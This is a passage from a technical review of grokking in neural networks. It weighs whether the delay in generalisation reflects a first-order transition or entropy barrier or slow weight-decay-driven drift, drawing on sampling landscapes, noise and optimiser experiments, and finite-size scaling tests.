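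### Fixed loss and fixed temperature

Zhang and colleagues also argue that grokking isn't first-order because equilibrium accuracy changes continuously with training loss. But training loss corresponds to energy, and when ice melts, the average density of the ice and water changes smoothly with energy even though it jumps with temperature. A kilogram of ice at 0 °C needs about 334 kilojoules to melt. After half of that heat is added, half of the ice has melted and the temperature is still 0 °C.

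A network can be a mixture too, as in the mixed phase of Rubin and colleagues. A made-up example shows what could happen to accuracy:

| Training loss | Test accuracy | Entropy (nats) | F at T = 0.9 | F at T = 1 | F at T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 8 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0% | 20 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Accuracy rises steadily from 0% to 100% as the loss falls from 20 to 0. But as the temperature falls through 1, the lowest free energy switches from the bottom row to the top row, and accuracy jumps. The entropy has no dip in the middle, but there is still a barrier. As the loss falls from 20 to 10, the entropy falls by 12 nats, so at temperature 1 the free energy rises by 2 units.

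A continuous curve against training loss therefore doesn't by itself rule out a first-order transition. The example doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' other argument, about the vertical part of the training path. The loss is nearly constant there, so a barrier could come only from entropy or from something the landscape leaves out.

### The convexity test

Physicists can detect a first-order transition from a curve of entropy against energy. Such a curve is normally concave, so its slope decreases as the energy rises. The slope at each energy equals 1/T, where T is the temperature at which that energy is typical. In the example above, the slope increases from 0.8 to 1.2, so the curve is convex. The probability of an energy E at temperature T is proportional to exp(S − E/T), and at T = 1 it then has two peaks, one at a low energy and one at a high energy, with unlikely energies between them.

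*Microcanonical entropy inflection points* (2011) defines a transition as first-order if the slope of the entropy curve is increasing at the relevant inflection point. *Difference of energy density of states in the Wang-Landau algorithm* (2012) relates this test to Maxwell's equal-area rule. On a graph of the slope, one draws a horizontal line so that the areas between the line and the curve are equal above and below the line. The line's height is 1/T at the transition. In the example, the line is at 1.0 and each area is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is the height of the barrier.

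Wang and Landau (2001), in *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, applied the sampling method from which WLMD descends to a system with a known first-order transition, the ten-state Potts model. Each site of an L × L grid takes one of ten values, and the energy falls by 1 for every pair of neighbours that match. At the transition temperature the energy distribution had two equal peaks with a valley between them:

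| L | Transition temperature | Depth of the valley relative to the peaks | Barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70135 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 |
| 200 | 0.701243 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.8 |

The barriers in the last column are the logarithms of the depths. They roughly double when L doubles, as expected if they came from the boundary between the two phases, whose length is proportional to L. The transition temperature approaches the exact value for an infinite grid, 0.701232. Wang and Landau found that the average energy changes smoothly with temperature when the scale is magnified, although it seems to jump on an ordinary plot.

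A simulation at fixed temperature has to cross the valley to get from one peak to the other. Wang and Landau quote a fitted formula for the time a round trip takes, which gives about 87 million sweeps of the grid for L = 100 and over a trillion for L = 200. Their own sampler crosses the valley easily because it visits all energies equally often. *Wang-Landau sampling in three-dimensional polymers* likewise reports that the probability minimum at a first-order transition "practically vanishes" under this method. Evidence against a barrier therefore has to come from the entropy that WLMD estimates, not from how easily it moves between memorising and generalising networks.

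A convex stretch in the entropy at one system size doesn't prove that a transition is first-order. *Microcanonical analysis of small systems* explains that the stretch comes from coexisting phases, in states that are unstable at fixed temperature. But *Continuous phase transitions with a convex dip in the microcanonical entropy* shows that the Baxter–Wu model and the four-state Potts model in two dimensions also have convex stretches at finite size, although their transitions are continuous. One therefore has to check how the stretch changes as the system grows.

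In ordinary matter, the convex stretch in the entropy per particle must disappear as the number of particles goes to infinity, so *Phase Transitions without Thermodynamic Limit* argues that first-order transitions may be easier to identify in finite systems. Neurons that all interact equally have no boundary between phases, so the convex stretch could persist in a network of any size.

### Running the test on the published landscapes

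Zhang and colleagues did not report a convexity test, but their landscapes contain most of the data for one. The first step is to add up the volumes at all accuracies for each training loss L, which gives the total entropy S as a function of ln L. The next is to calculate

dS/dL = (1/L) × dS/d(ln L).

If dS/dL falls steadily as the loss rises, every temperature has a single typical loss, but if it rises anywhere, some temperature has two. In practice, a rise would appear as a range of losses in which doubling the loss more than doubles dS/d(ln L). An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has no such range. When k weights matter, the volume below a loss L grows as L^(k/2), so dS/d(ln L) stays at k/2 however large the loss is.

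Both peaks would have to lie within the range of losses that the sampler covered properly. The artificial entropy that keeps the sampler away from high losses might exclude one of the two states.

If two peaks did appear, they would most likely belong to networks that have learned nothing and networks that generalise, because memorising networks are rare at equilibrium in these landscapes. The transformer would then have a first-order transition similar to the one Rubin and colleagues calculated for modular addition. This would contradict the general claim that no such transition exists, but it wouldn't show that a memorising network has to cross a barrier to generalise.

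### The missing weight decay

Zhang and colleagues identify the energy with the training loss. Yet they trained the networks that grokked with weight decay. If weight decay works like an energy, the free energy includes a term proportional to the squared norm of the weights, and a uniform weighting leaves it out. (The correspondence is only approximate for AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss.)

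If a network's norm has to rise before it can generalise, weight decay creates a barrier that their landscapes don't show. Weight decay might instead help the network generalise, since Nanda and colleagues found that it removes memorised answers late in training. It could also do both, as in the simplified model of Varma and colleagues, where weight decay can favour generalising and still create a barrier even though the training loss stays constant.

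The weighting also determines which networks dominate the count. Networks with a norm of 30 have about 100,000 nats less entropy than the whole bounded region, by a rough estimate from the transformer's size and the bounds on its weights. They therefore make no noticeable difference to the main landscapes, although weight decay could easily make them the most probable.

Giving low-norm networks more weight afterwards can't correct for this, because the sampler would hardly ever have visited any. It would have to run again with the penalty included. The landscapes at norm 30 provide some of the missing evidence. There too, the equilibrium networks generalise well at low loss, which suggests that this finding doesn't depend on the norm. But these landscapes can't show whether a barrier exists, because they don't include severely memorising networks.

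### What bounds can remove

The student network of Rubin and colleagues shows how much the shape of the sampled region can matter, even when the variance of the weights stays the same. Before any data are taken into account, each of the network's input weights has a variance of 0.5/150, which is also the variance of a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1.

If the teacher depends equally on all 150 inputs, that expectation is roughly right. At the transition, the outer minimum is at an overlap of 0.72. Without data, a neuron with that overlap is about 78 nats rarer than one with no overlap under the Gaussian prior, and about 88 nats rarer under the uniform distribution. The extra 10 nats would move the transition but not eliminate it.

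If the teacher depends on only one input, nothing changes under the Gaussian prior, because it treats all directions alike. But under the uniform distribution, no neuron can have an overlap above 0.1, so neither the specialised state nor the transition exists.

Zhang and colleagues chose their bounds to cover the weights that networks typically reach in training, which makes such an extreme effect unlikely. A milder effect is possible at low loss, because a network lowers its loss by scoring correct answers further above the others. With 67 possible answers and the same margin for every correct answer, that margin must be about 8.2 for ln L to reach −4, and about 12.2 for −8. If memorising takes larger weights for the same margin, as Varma and colleagues propose, memorising networks reach the bounds first. Part of the apparent shortage of memorising networks at low loss could then come from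 the bounds. Repeating the main runs with wider bounds would show how large this part is.

### Rescaling the axes

Entropy on a landscape also depends on the scale of the axes, because stretching an axis spreads the same volume over a longer interval. If a new scale y replaces the accuracy A, the entropy changes from S to

S + ln(dA/dy).

Statisticians often replace a proportion A with its log-odds, y = ln(A/(1 − A)). Since dA/dy = A(1 − A), this change shifts the entropy by ln(A(1 − A)), which is −4.2 nats at an accuracy of 1.5%, −1.4 at 50% and −4.6 at 99%. An entropy curve that is flat against accuracy would therefore have a hump of about 3 nats against log-odds, and one that is flat against log-odds would have a dip of about 3 nats against accuracy.

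These shifts are small compared with the differences the landscapes must contain. Suppose that, on the operation the transformer couldn't learn, networks guess independently on each of the roughly 2,245 test cells. By the binomial formula, networks with 20% accuracy would then be about 790 nats below those with the most common accuracy, 1.5%, and networks with every answer right would be about 9,400 nats below. No reasonable change of scale could reverse slopes this large.

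A much smaller barrier could still matter. Zhang and colleagues report that AdamW generalises on x + y after about 2,000 steps. If the factor C in the escape-time rule is one step, a barrier of about 7.6 nats could cause that delay. A dip of this depth would be only 1% of a range of 760 nats, and it might fit within a few bins next to the memorising state. Excluding it would require a landscape accurate to within a few nats there, and at that level the choice of scale begins to matter too.

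The choice of coordinate also matters for the cubic teacher, where the barrier at the transition is only 1.5 nats. Using the square of the overlap as the order parameter shrinks the barrier that a specialised neuron must cross to return to about 0.9 nats. This change of scale changes the barrier by the same amount at any system size, so it becomes unimportant as the input dimension grows and the barrier rises.

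### What a first-order account has to explain

A landscape could hide a barrier, but that possibility is not evidence that it does. In the coordinates that Zhang and colleagues use, the memorising state is not a local maximum of entropy. Anyone who thinks a barrier holds the network back has to specify what it consists of, such as a neck that doesn't show up in accuracy or a penalty on the norm, and then measure it.

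Rubin and colleagues' theory doesn't yet include a memorising state in which a network could be trapped. Researchers could look for such a state directly with a sampler that includes weight decay and uses a measure of the network's internal features as one axis.

Another possibility is that the network only moves slowly through the space of weights, with no hidden barrier. This explanation is simpler, and no measurement so far favours a hidden barrier over it.

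### Has the sampler converged?

The landscapes are only as reliable as their sampling. Zhang and colleagues stopped sampling when a landscape no longer changed substantially, after 60 million updates for x + y, 80 million for x² + y and 20 million for the operation that the network couldn't learn.

Their criterion is weaker than it sounds, because the sampler's updates shrink as 1/t. In a run of 60 million updates, the last 10 million add only about a quarter as much as another 60 million would. The landscape will therefore change little near the end, even if it is wrong. Comparing the landscapes after 60 million and 120 million updates would be more convincing.

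Physicists usually require that the sampler has visited all values about equally often. In *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, Wang and Landau reduced the size of the updates only after every energy had received at least 80% of the average number of visits. Some rules are stricter because a sampler can settle on a wrong answer. *Interface tension of the 3d 4-state Potts model using the Wang-Landau algorithm* (2011) warns that this can happen under a common rule that requires 1/√(ln f) visits to each energy, where ln f is the size of an update, and that requiring 1/ln f visits is safer. For updates of 10⁻⁸ nats, the two rules require 10,000 and 100 million visits to each energy, respectively.

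A neck that does not show up in the landscape would also slow the sampler. WLMD pushes a network towards accuracies it has visited less often, but that push does not direct it to the neck. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009), a review of a different method for rare events, warns that a poorly chosen order parameter wastes effort and can give wrong results when the sample is small.

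Wang and Landau guarded against a similar problem by periodically restarting their walks from independent configurations, to make all configurations with a given energy equally accessible. For the transformer, one could start some copies of the sampler from networks that AdamW had trained to memorise and others from networks that generalise. If both groups produced the same landscape, the case against a barrier would be much stronger.

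The eight copies that Zhang and colleagues ran don't provide this check. The copies regularly pooled their estimates and continued from the shared average, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

### The use of test answers

WLMD uses the test answers to steer its sampler, but this doesn't bias the measured volumes once it has converged, because the entropy estimate compensates for the steering.

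The large volume at high accuracy on x + y almost certainly comes from networks that use some regularity in the table, rather than from networks that memorise the test cells as well as the training cells. The transformer has about 45 weights for every cell of the table, so it may well be able to memorise them all, but networks that do so should be extremely rare. If networks that memorise the training cells guess on the test cells, only one in about e^9,400 of them would get every test answer right, by the estimate above.

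Smoothing the accuracy is a more practical concern. Zhang and colleagues used a slope of 7 in their smoothing formula, where Yang and colleagues used 5. Even with the steeper slope, a network that gets every test answer wrong by a margin of 0.1 has a smoothed accuracy of 33%. Enough such networks could fill in a dip at intermediate accuracy. But smoothing probably doesn't explain the result, because the smoothing error was small for most of the run in the earlier study, and the landscapes with test loss don't involve smoothing.

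The version with test loss also provides a check on convergence. The training and test sets are random halves of the same table, so swapping the two axes should leave the landscape almost the same, apart from differences due to the particular split. A clear asymmetry would mean that the sampler had not converged.

The method still lacks a positive control, a run in which it finds a barrier where one exists. The student network of Rubin and colleagues would be a suitable test if weight decay were included and a neuron's overlap were one of the axes. At an input dimension of 1,500, their formula predicts a barrier of about 15 nats at the transition, which a converged sampler should be able to detect.

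## Does training wait behind a barrier or only move slowly?

The length of the delay can help to decide whether there is a barrier. If noise has to carry the network over one, the average remaining wait should stay the same however long the network has already waited. When the average wait is 3,000 steps, a network that has already waited 2,000 still has 3,000 to go on average. If the network instead drifts steadily towards the general solution, the remaining wait should get shorter with every step.

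| Test | Noise carries the network over a barrier | The network moves slowly without a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run many times | waits vary about as much as their average | waits cluster around their average |
| Remove all noise | the network never generalises | it still generalises |
| Change the weight decay | the wait changes exponentially with the barrier's height | the wait is inversely proportional to weight decay, if weight decay drives the motion |
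| Copy a memorising network and continue with different noise | the copies leave at very different times | the copies generalise at about the same time |

### An entropy barrier on paper

In *How to explain grokking*, Kozyrev (2025) argues that an entropy barrier causes the delay. He models training as gradient descent with random kicks. After memorising, the network wanders through the region of zero training loss, which contains narrow ravines and wide valleys. The general solution most likely lies in a wide valley. Kozyrev models the rate at which networks reach it with Eyring's formula from chemistry, in which the wait grows exponentially with the free-energy barrier, as in the escape-time rule. Since the loss is zero throughout the region, only the volumes matter, and the wait is proportional to V₀/V₁, where V₀ is the volume of the region where the network starts and V₁ is the volume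 of the transition state it must pass through.

The formula could explain why more data shortens the delay. Kozyrev assumes that each additional training example removes the same percentage of the starting volume V₀ and hardly changes V₁. The delay then falls exponentially as the dataset grows, which is what Power and colleagues observed.

The size of the predicted effect is a problem, though. The permutation task of Power and colleagues has 120 possible answers, so about one memorising network in 120 would fit an additional example by luck. Removing one example should therefore make the wait about 120 times longer. Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the data, which is at least 36 examples, lengthened it by only 40–50%. The formula could still hold if V₁ shrank almost as fast as V₀, but then Kozyrev's explanation of the trend would fail.

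It is also unclear where the bottleneck is, because Kozyrev describes the neighbourhood of the general solution both as a high-entropy valley, which is large, and as the transition state, which has to be small to cause a delay.

Kozyrev gives another argument that doesn't need a barrier. Gradient descent covers a distance proportional to the number of steps, but a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of that number. If a network memorises by descent and generalises by a random walk over a similar distance, one that memorises in 1,000 steps should generalise in about 1,000² = 1 million, roughly as in the best-known run of Power and colleagues. But this assumes that a random step is as long as a step of descent. If it were a tenth as long, the estimate would be 100 million steps. Kozyrev reports no measurements or simulations of his own, so both arguments remain untested.

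### Barriers on level ground

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) measured entropic barriers in image classifiers that don't grok. Paths of low loss often connect classifiers trained from different random starts, yet training rarely moves along these paths. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to curvature.

The paper's toy model is a valley with a level floor. The loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley and x is the position across it, so a larger g means steeper walls. Noise of temperature T spreads the network across a width proportional to √(T/g). Steep stretches therefore have less room, and their free energy is higher by (T/2) ln g. (The paper has T ln g, but averaging its loss function gives half of that.) If the walls become twice as steep in 20 directions, the barrier is 10T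 ln 2, and the wait is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times longer at any temperature, as expected for an entropy barrier.

In the real classifiers, the curvature rose between the ends of the paths, although the loss stayed low. Di Carlo and colleagues then started networks partway along a path and trained them with stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly projecting them back onto the path. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even when the loss increased slightly along the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which strengthen the noise.

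This is good evidence that flat regions of the loss can contain barriers. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that similar barriers may separate solutions that generalise from solutions that overfit, but they leave this for future work. They also consider what keeps a generalising network from drifting into overfitting, not what keeps a memorising network from generalising. The force comes from noise, so it vanishes when training has none.

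### Networks trapped on purpose

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ersoy and Wiesner, reports the most direct experiments on escape. The barrier in their networks is in the energy, which here includes a penalty on the squared weights (L2 regularisation). The networks are linear, with three layers of weights and ten neurons in each of the two hidden layers. They learn two features, which are correlations between inputs and outputs, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8.

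To represent a feature with strength λ, the network multiplies one factor from each layer, and the penalty is smallest when each factor is λ^(1/3). For a feature whose true strength is s, the regularised loss is

½(λ − s)² + (3β/2) λ^(2/3),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Near λ = 0 the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls, so learning a little of the feature costs more than it gains. The state λ = 0 is then a local minimum, separated by a barrier from the state in which the network has learned the feature. With two layers, the penalty would be proportional to λ and there would be no barrier.

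Ersoy and Wiesner trapped networks by first training them under a penalty so strong that they lost one or both features. They then lowered β to 0.32 and continued training, with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64 examples from a training set of 512:

| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 10 epochs |
| Only the stronger feature | about 5,500 epochs |
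| Neither feature | more than 10,000 epochs |

The trapped networks changed abruptly after a long plateau, which looks like grokking. But the randomly initialised networks learned both features almost at once. Ordinary grokking networks also start from random weights and don't need to be trapped.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested whether noise drove the escapes by varying its strength. The effective temperature is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Under the escape-time rule, the logarithm of the average escape time τ should therefore rise linearly with B/η (an Arrhenius law). They kept B at 64 and did 50 runs at each of five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005. The results were close to a straight line (R² = 0.991), and its slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05.

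The fit supports escape by noise, but less strongly than its R² suggests. If the waits were proportional to 1/η, as for a network sliding downhill in small steps, the same fit to these five learning rates would still give an R² of 0.91. The learning rate of 0.08 used in the trapping experiments is also outside the fitted range. The 50 escape times could provide a useful independent check, because if noise drives the escape, their spread should be about as large as their average.

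The published barrier heights don't agree with the published formula. For s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, Ersoy and Wiesner put the top of the barrier at λ ≈ 0.41, with a height of about 0.003. Their formula puts it at λ ≈ 0.09, with a height of about 0.028. The formula also makes the learned state about 0.02 higher than the unlearned one, so the trapped networks should have tended to stay in the unlearned state. The two states only become level at β ≈ 0.295. The caption for these runs gives β as 0.03, where the learned state is lower, but the barrier there is only about 0.00002.

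Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap between 0.003 and 0.15 to the extra volume and curvature effects of a 170-dimensional space. But their correction is proportional to temperature, so dividing it by temperature leaves a constant, which shifts the line on an Arrhenius plot without changing its slope. An error in converting the learning rate into a temperature would change the slope and could account for part of the gap.

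### A trap without memorising

The larger difficulty is that these networks cannot memorise their training data. A linear network can fit only linear relationships, which cannot capture the random variation in the outputs. With 512 examples, training and test error fall together when the network escapes, so there is no long period of perfect training performance.

Ersoy and Wiesner also ran a version with only 25 training examples and β = 0.0025. Training error dropped to a plateau below the test error. After about 1,500 epochs, the network learned the weaker feature and the test error fell sharply. They present this as the canonical grokking curve and conclude that grokking does not require memorising. An earlier abstract of *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* says that the delay appears "without invoking memorization or generalization as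 concepts".

The run with 25 examples is weak evidence for a barrier. Its stated batch size of 64 is larger than the training set, so unless the batches contained repeats, every step used all the data and there was no sampling noise to drive an escape. The formula also gives a barrier of only about 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.0025 for a feature of strength 0.8. A simpler explanation is that the weaker feature grows slowly from near zero, because the gradient for each layer's factor is proportional to the product of the other two factors. That would produce a plateau even with a negligible barrier.

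The experiments show that a regularised network can stay for a long time in a state that lacks a feature. To explain grokking in a transformer, one would still have to show that memorising puts the network into such a state and that noise gets it out.

### Grokking without noise

Transformers can grok in training that has no noise. Zhang and colleagues used the full training set at every step, so their AdamW runs had no sampling noise. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, also left out dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Copies of the same network then remained identical, but the network still grokked.

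This is the strongest evidence against a noise-driven escape in these transformers. If the network needed sampling noise to cross an energy barrier, it would never cross when trained on the full dataset. The type of barrier that Di Carlo and colleagues measured would not exist under full-dataset training, because noise produces the force behind it. The network also could not find a narrow exit by random search if nothing in its training were random.

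Even without noise, training can make sudden jumps, which might take a network over a low barrier. Chan and colleagues mention the instability of adaptive optimisers such as Adam among the proposed causes of grokking. But Gromov's network grokked under plain gradient descent, which has no adaptive steps.

None of this rules out a barrier in noisy training. Rubin and colleagues trained their networks with noise, including the ones with 600 examples, so a barrier could have delayed those networks even if none delayed the transformers.

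### Memorising as rapid cooling

Zhang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing training to the making of glass. The molecules in a liquid have time to form a crystal if it cools slowly, but if it cools quickly they get stuck in a disordered arrangement and move only slowly towards a better one. In the analogy, AdamW lowers the training loss so fast that the network memorises, although generalising networks occupy a larger volume at the same loss.

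They attribute the slowness to small gradients. Once a network answers the training examples correctly and confidently, changing its weights hardly affects the loss, so the gradient is small. This can't be the whole explanation for AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent size and so partly compensates when all the gradients shrink. Zhang and colleagues argue that this uneven scaling can slow training further by damping some updates.

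The analogy with glass is also limited. A real glass usually relaxes because heat jostles its molecules past their neighbours, which is a kind of small-scale barrier crossing. The noiseless transformers had nothing like heat, and their weights kept changing because the gradients and weight decay never quite vanished.

Zhang and colleagues support the analogy with their runs at a fixed norm of 30, in which the usual delay disappeared. A barrier would explain this result if the trap lies at a higher norm, because the network could never enter it. The result would also follow if the delay is the time weight decay takes to lower the norm, because the norm would already be low enough at the start.

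### How WanD works

Zhang and colleagues' other evidence is WanD, an optimiser they adapted from their entropy sampler. The sampler uses test accuracy to direct its pushes on the network, but WanD's basic version uses only the training loss L. Like the sampler, it accelerates the weights away from values it has visited often, and adds friction and random kicks. Each push is the gradient of ln L multiplied by the slope of the running entropy estimate.

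An artificial entropy at high losses pushes the network towards low losses from the start. The logarithm also counteracts the shrinking gradients, because the gradient of ln L is the gradient of L divided by L. At a loss of 0.0001, this division makes the push 10,000 times larger.

On x + y modulo 67, the network trained with WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, with hardly any gap between training and test accuracy. A thousand steps took about 50 seconds, compared with 72 for AdamW. The weight norm kept growing and reached about 175, nearly six times the norm in the runs held at 30. A network can therefore generalise without its norm falling into a low range, contrary to theories that attribute grokking entirely to the norm.

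AdamW also needed about 2,000 steps to generalise on this task, so WanD must have closed the gap between fitting the training data and generalising mainly by fitting the data later.

On x² + y, a mixture of WanD and AdamW generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone. But Zhang and colleagues set WanD's share of the mixture to (2A − 1)², where A is the network's test accuracy. This gives the optimiser information about the test set, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The formula also contradicts their description. They say WanD's share rises and then falls, but under the formula it falls from nearly 1 to 0 as accuracy reaches 50%, then rises again.

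Zhang and colleagues introduced the mixture because WanD becomes unstable near generalisation. They don't identify the cause, but dividing by the loss probably contributes. In these runs, the artificial entropy pushed the network until ln L reached −8, where the division multiplies the gradient by about 3,000. WanD is also sensitive to its settings, especially the learning rate, temperature and friction, and they have tested it only on arithmetic.

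WanD's success doesn't show whether training is moving slowly or waiting behind a barrier, because WanD both strengthens the gradients and adds noise. Stronger gradients would speed up slow training, while noise would help a network cross a barrier. Running WanD without the noise would separate the two effects.

### Swapping the weights

Chan and colleagues object that the group's earlier entropy analysis "does not characterize the dynamics directly". That analysis attributed the delay to weak gradients and slow movement without measuring the movement. They therefore tracked the weights of the same type of transformer during training on x² + y modulo 67, averaging over 20 runs and using 70% of the table for training instead of 50%.

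The weights slowed down during training. A layer's average displacement over a 20-epoch window fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 by epoch 100, when the network was memorising, and to about 0.0001 by the end of the run at epoch 10,000. A network trapped in a well would also hardly move, so the slowdown alone doesn't rule out a barrier.

The shape of the path is more informative. Chan and colleagues compare the path's length with the distance between its ends and express the result as a fractal dimension. A straight path has dimension 1 because the distance grows in proportion to the length, while a random walk has dimension 2 because the distance grows only as the square root of the length. After memorisation the dimension fell to about 1, so the network was moving slowly but steadily in one direction rather than fluctuating inside a well. The finding is limited because the window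 was short and the noise that Chan and colleagues added for the measurement was weak. Without noise, the dimension would automatically be 1.

They then tried to speed up generalisation with a method from the physics of glasses, in which a simulation exchanges the identities of particles so that a jammed material can rearrange. Their version, SAM-Swap, exchanges the values of random pairs of weights in any layer whose fractal dimension drops below 1.1. The number of pairs is 1% of the number of weights, so about 2% of the weights change place. The method undoes the swaps if the training loss afterwards exceeds its value at the start of training.

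With the swaps, the network generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. The swap runs had no weight decay, and swapping values doesn't change the norm, so directly reducing the norm can't explain the improvement. Large random noise (a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight) also made the network generalise sooner.

Chan and colleagues interpret this as a release from glassy arrest, but a barrier account would predict it too. A swap could move a network across a barrier in one jump, as the word "tunneling" in their title suggests. The swap could also raise the training loss, which would restore the faded gradients. The limit on the loss is loose enough that a swap could destroy much of what the network has memorised, and training would then partly start over.

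### Copies of a memorising network

Chan and colleagues also copied a network at a chosen moment in training and gave each copy different weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. Copies made at the very start of training drifted apart. Copies made at epoch 100 or 1,000 remained almost perfectly correlated for a long time, and late in the run they separated only slightly.

They compare this with the ageing of glass, in which older samples respond more slowly to a disturbance. We would also expect it if a memorising network's weights already determine its course. If chance decided when and where the network escaped, the copies should separate as some left the memorising state and others remained in it. But the noise was too weak to change the training curves, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained with strong noise.

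The correlation is an indirect test, because two copies could generalise at different times and still have similar weights. Comparing when the copies generalise would be more direct. One could also make copies at several points on the plateau. If training drifts steadily, later copies would need less additional time, but if it has to escape over a barrier, the average remaining wait would be the same at every point.

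### Weight decay as a clock

Several recent theories derive a delay from weight decay alone. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with a small weight decay λ has two phases. The network first moves quickly to a set of weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift along this set towards a smaller norm. The proof involves no noise and no barrier. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reached a similar conclusion for very small learning rates and weight decay, and reproduced the delay in a two-layer network by simulating the gradients he derived.

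Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, explains which part of this drift affects test performance. When a network has more weights than it needs, some changes to the weights leave all its training answers the same but alter its answers elsewhere. The training loss can't correct errors in these directions. Only weight decay can, by shrinking them a little at every step. For a model that is linear in its weights, the time to shrink such an error from size A to size ε is approximately

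(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(A/ε),

where η is the learning rate and β is now the momentum, the fraction of each update that carries over to the next.

Kim also tested the formula on a nonlinear network learning addition modulo 17, trained without noise on 158 of the 289 cells in the addition table. At η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 1,670 steps. The network memorised the training data after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. According to the formula, an error would shrink about 430-fold in the time between the two. In a sweep of 27 settings, the runs that reached 90% did so in a time nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01.

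Like the power law in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, this relationship is evidence against a barrier. However, Kim used only one starting point and one split of the data. The network's features also changed during grokking, and the linear theory doesn't account for that change. And the mechanism can't explain grokking without weight decay, which Power and colleagues saw in a million-step run.

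We also can't tell from this relationship what the network learns during the delay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that the delay depends on learning rate and weight decay in the same way whether the network's features are fixed or learned.

Repeated runs provide a more direct test of chance. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint from a company research group, trained networks from ten random seeds at each of four strengths of weight decay:

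| Weight decay | Average delay (steps) | Spread (steps) | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1,229 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 539 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 320 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 374 | 18% |

A tenfold increase in weight decay shortened the delay about sixfold, somewhat less than exact inverse proportion would give. The spread in delays is more informative. For escape over a single barrier, it should be close to 100% of the average delay, even if every network started from the same weights, but the reported spread is 10–18%. If the published figures are standard errors rather than standard deviations, the true spread is about three times larger, still well below 100%.

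A long series of small barriers could also produce such regular timing, because the random waits would average out. For a spread of 10%, a network would have to cross about 100 similar barriers in a row. Crossing that many barriers would be almost the same as moving slowly, and no single crossing would correspond to the jump in test accuracy.

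## What do tests at several problem sizes show?

A transition and a crossover can look identical at one problem size, and then more precise measurements at that size won't distinguish them. Suppose a network's order parameter rises as the training fraction (the share of the table used for training) increases, and the rise is 0.05 wide at modulus p = 100. If the width is 5/p, it shrinks to 0.0125 at p = 400 and approaches zero as p grows, so the change is a true transition. If the width instead stays at 0.05 for every p, the change is a crossover.

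Physicists tell the cases apart by finite-size scaling. They first check that the change sharpens as the system grows, then that the curves for different sizes cross at a shared value of the control parameter, and then that the fluctuations there keep growing. They ask about the transition's order only if all of this holds. Rubin and colleagues compared four sizes of their student network and saw the change sharpen. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi and colleagues (2026) went through the whole sequence with transformers that grok.

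### The Binder cumulant

The test for a shared crossing uses the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets are averages over many samples. In a magnet, m can be positive or negative. Above the transition temperature its values form a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U = 0. Below it they form two narrow peaks at equal distances from zero. Then ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩², so U = 2/3. Larger magnets come closer to these two values, so their curves are steeper.

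The curves cross at the transition because the effect of size cancels there. Near a continuous transition at training fraction f_c, the order parameter should follow

m = p^(−β/ν) × F[(f − f_c) p^(1/ν)],

with the same function F at every size and with constants β and ν called critical exponents. The power of p in front appears four times in ⟨m⁴⟩ and four times in ⟨m²⟩², so it drops out of U. At f = f_c the bracket is zero for every p, so U has the same value at every size.

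A strongly negative U can be a sign of a first-order transition. If 10% of a magnet's states have m = ±1 and the rest have m near 0, U is 1 − 0.1/(3 × 0.01), or about −2.3. For an order parameter that is always positive, though, the values are harder to interpret, as three samples of ten networks show:

| Values of m | ⟨m²⟩ | ⟨m⁴⟩ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak: two 2s, six 3s, two 4s | 9.4 | 103 | 0.61 |
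| Two equal peaks: five 1s, five 5s | 13 | 313 | 0.38 |
| Two unequal peaks: eight 1s, two 5s | 5.8 | 125.8 | −0.25 |

With two narrow peaks, U is negative only if the upper peak holds less than a third of the networks. A single peak with a long tail can also make U negative. For example, U is −1 for an exponential distribution.

### Thirteen primes, then six larger ones

Bi and colleagues used the modulus p as the system size and the training fraction as the control parameter. In every run, they trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 for up to 40,000 steps, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. They chose p because increasing it makes the task larger within the same family, whereas changing the width or depth would change the model. Restricting p to primes avoids the extra subgroups that composite moduli introduce.

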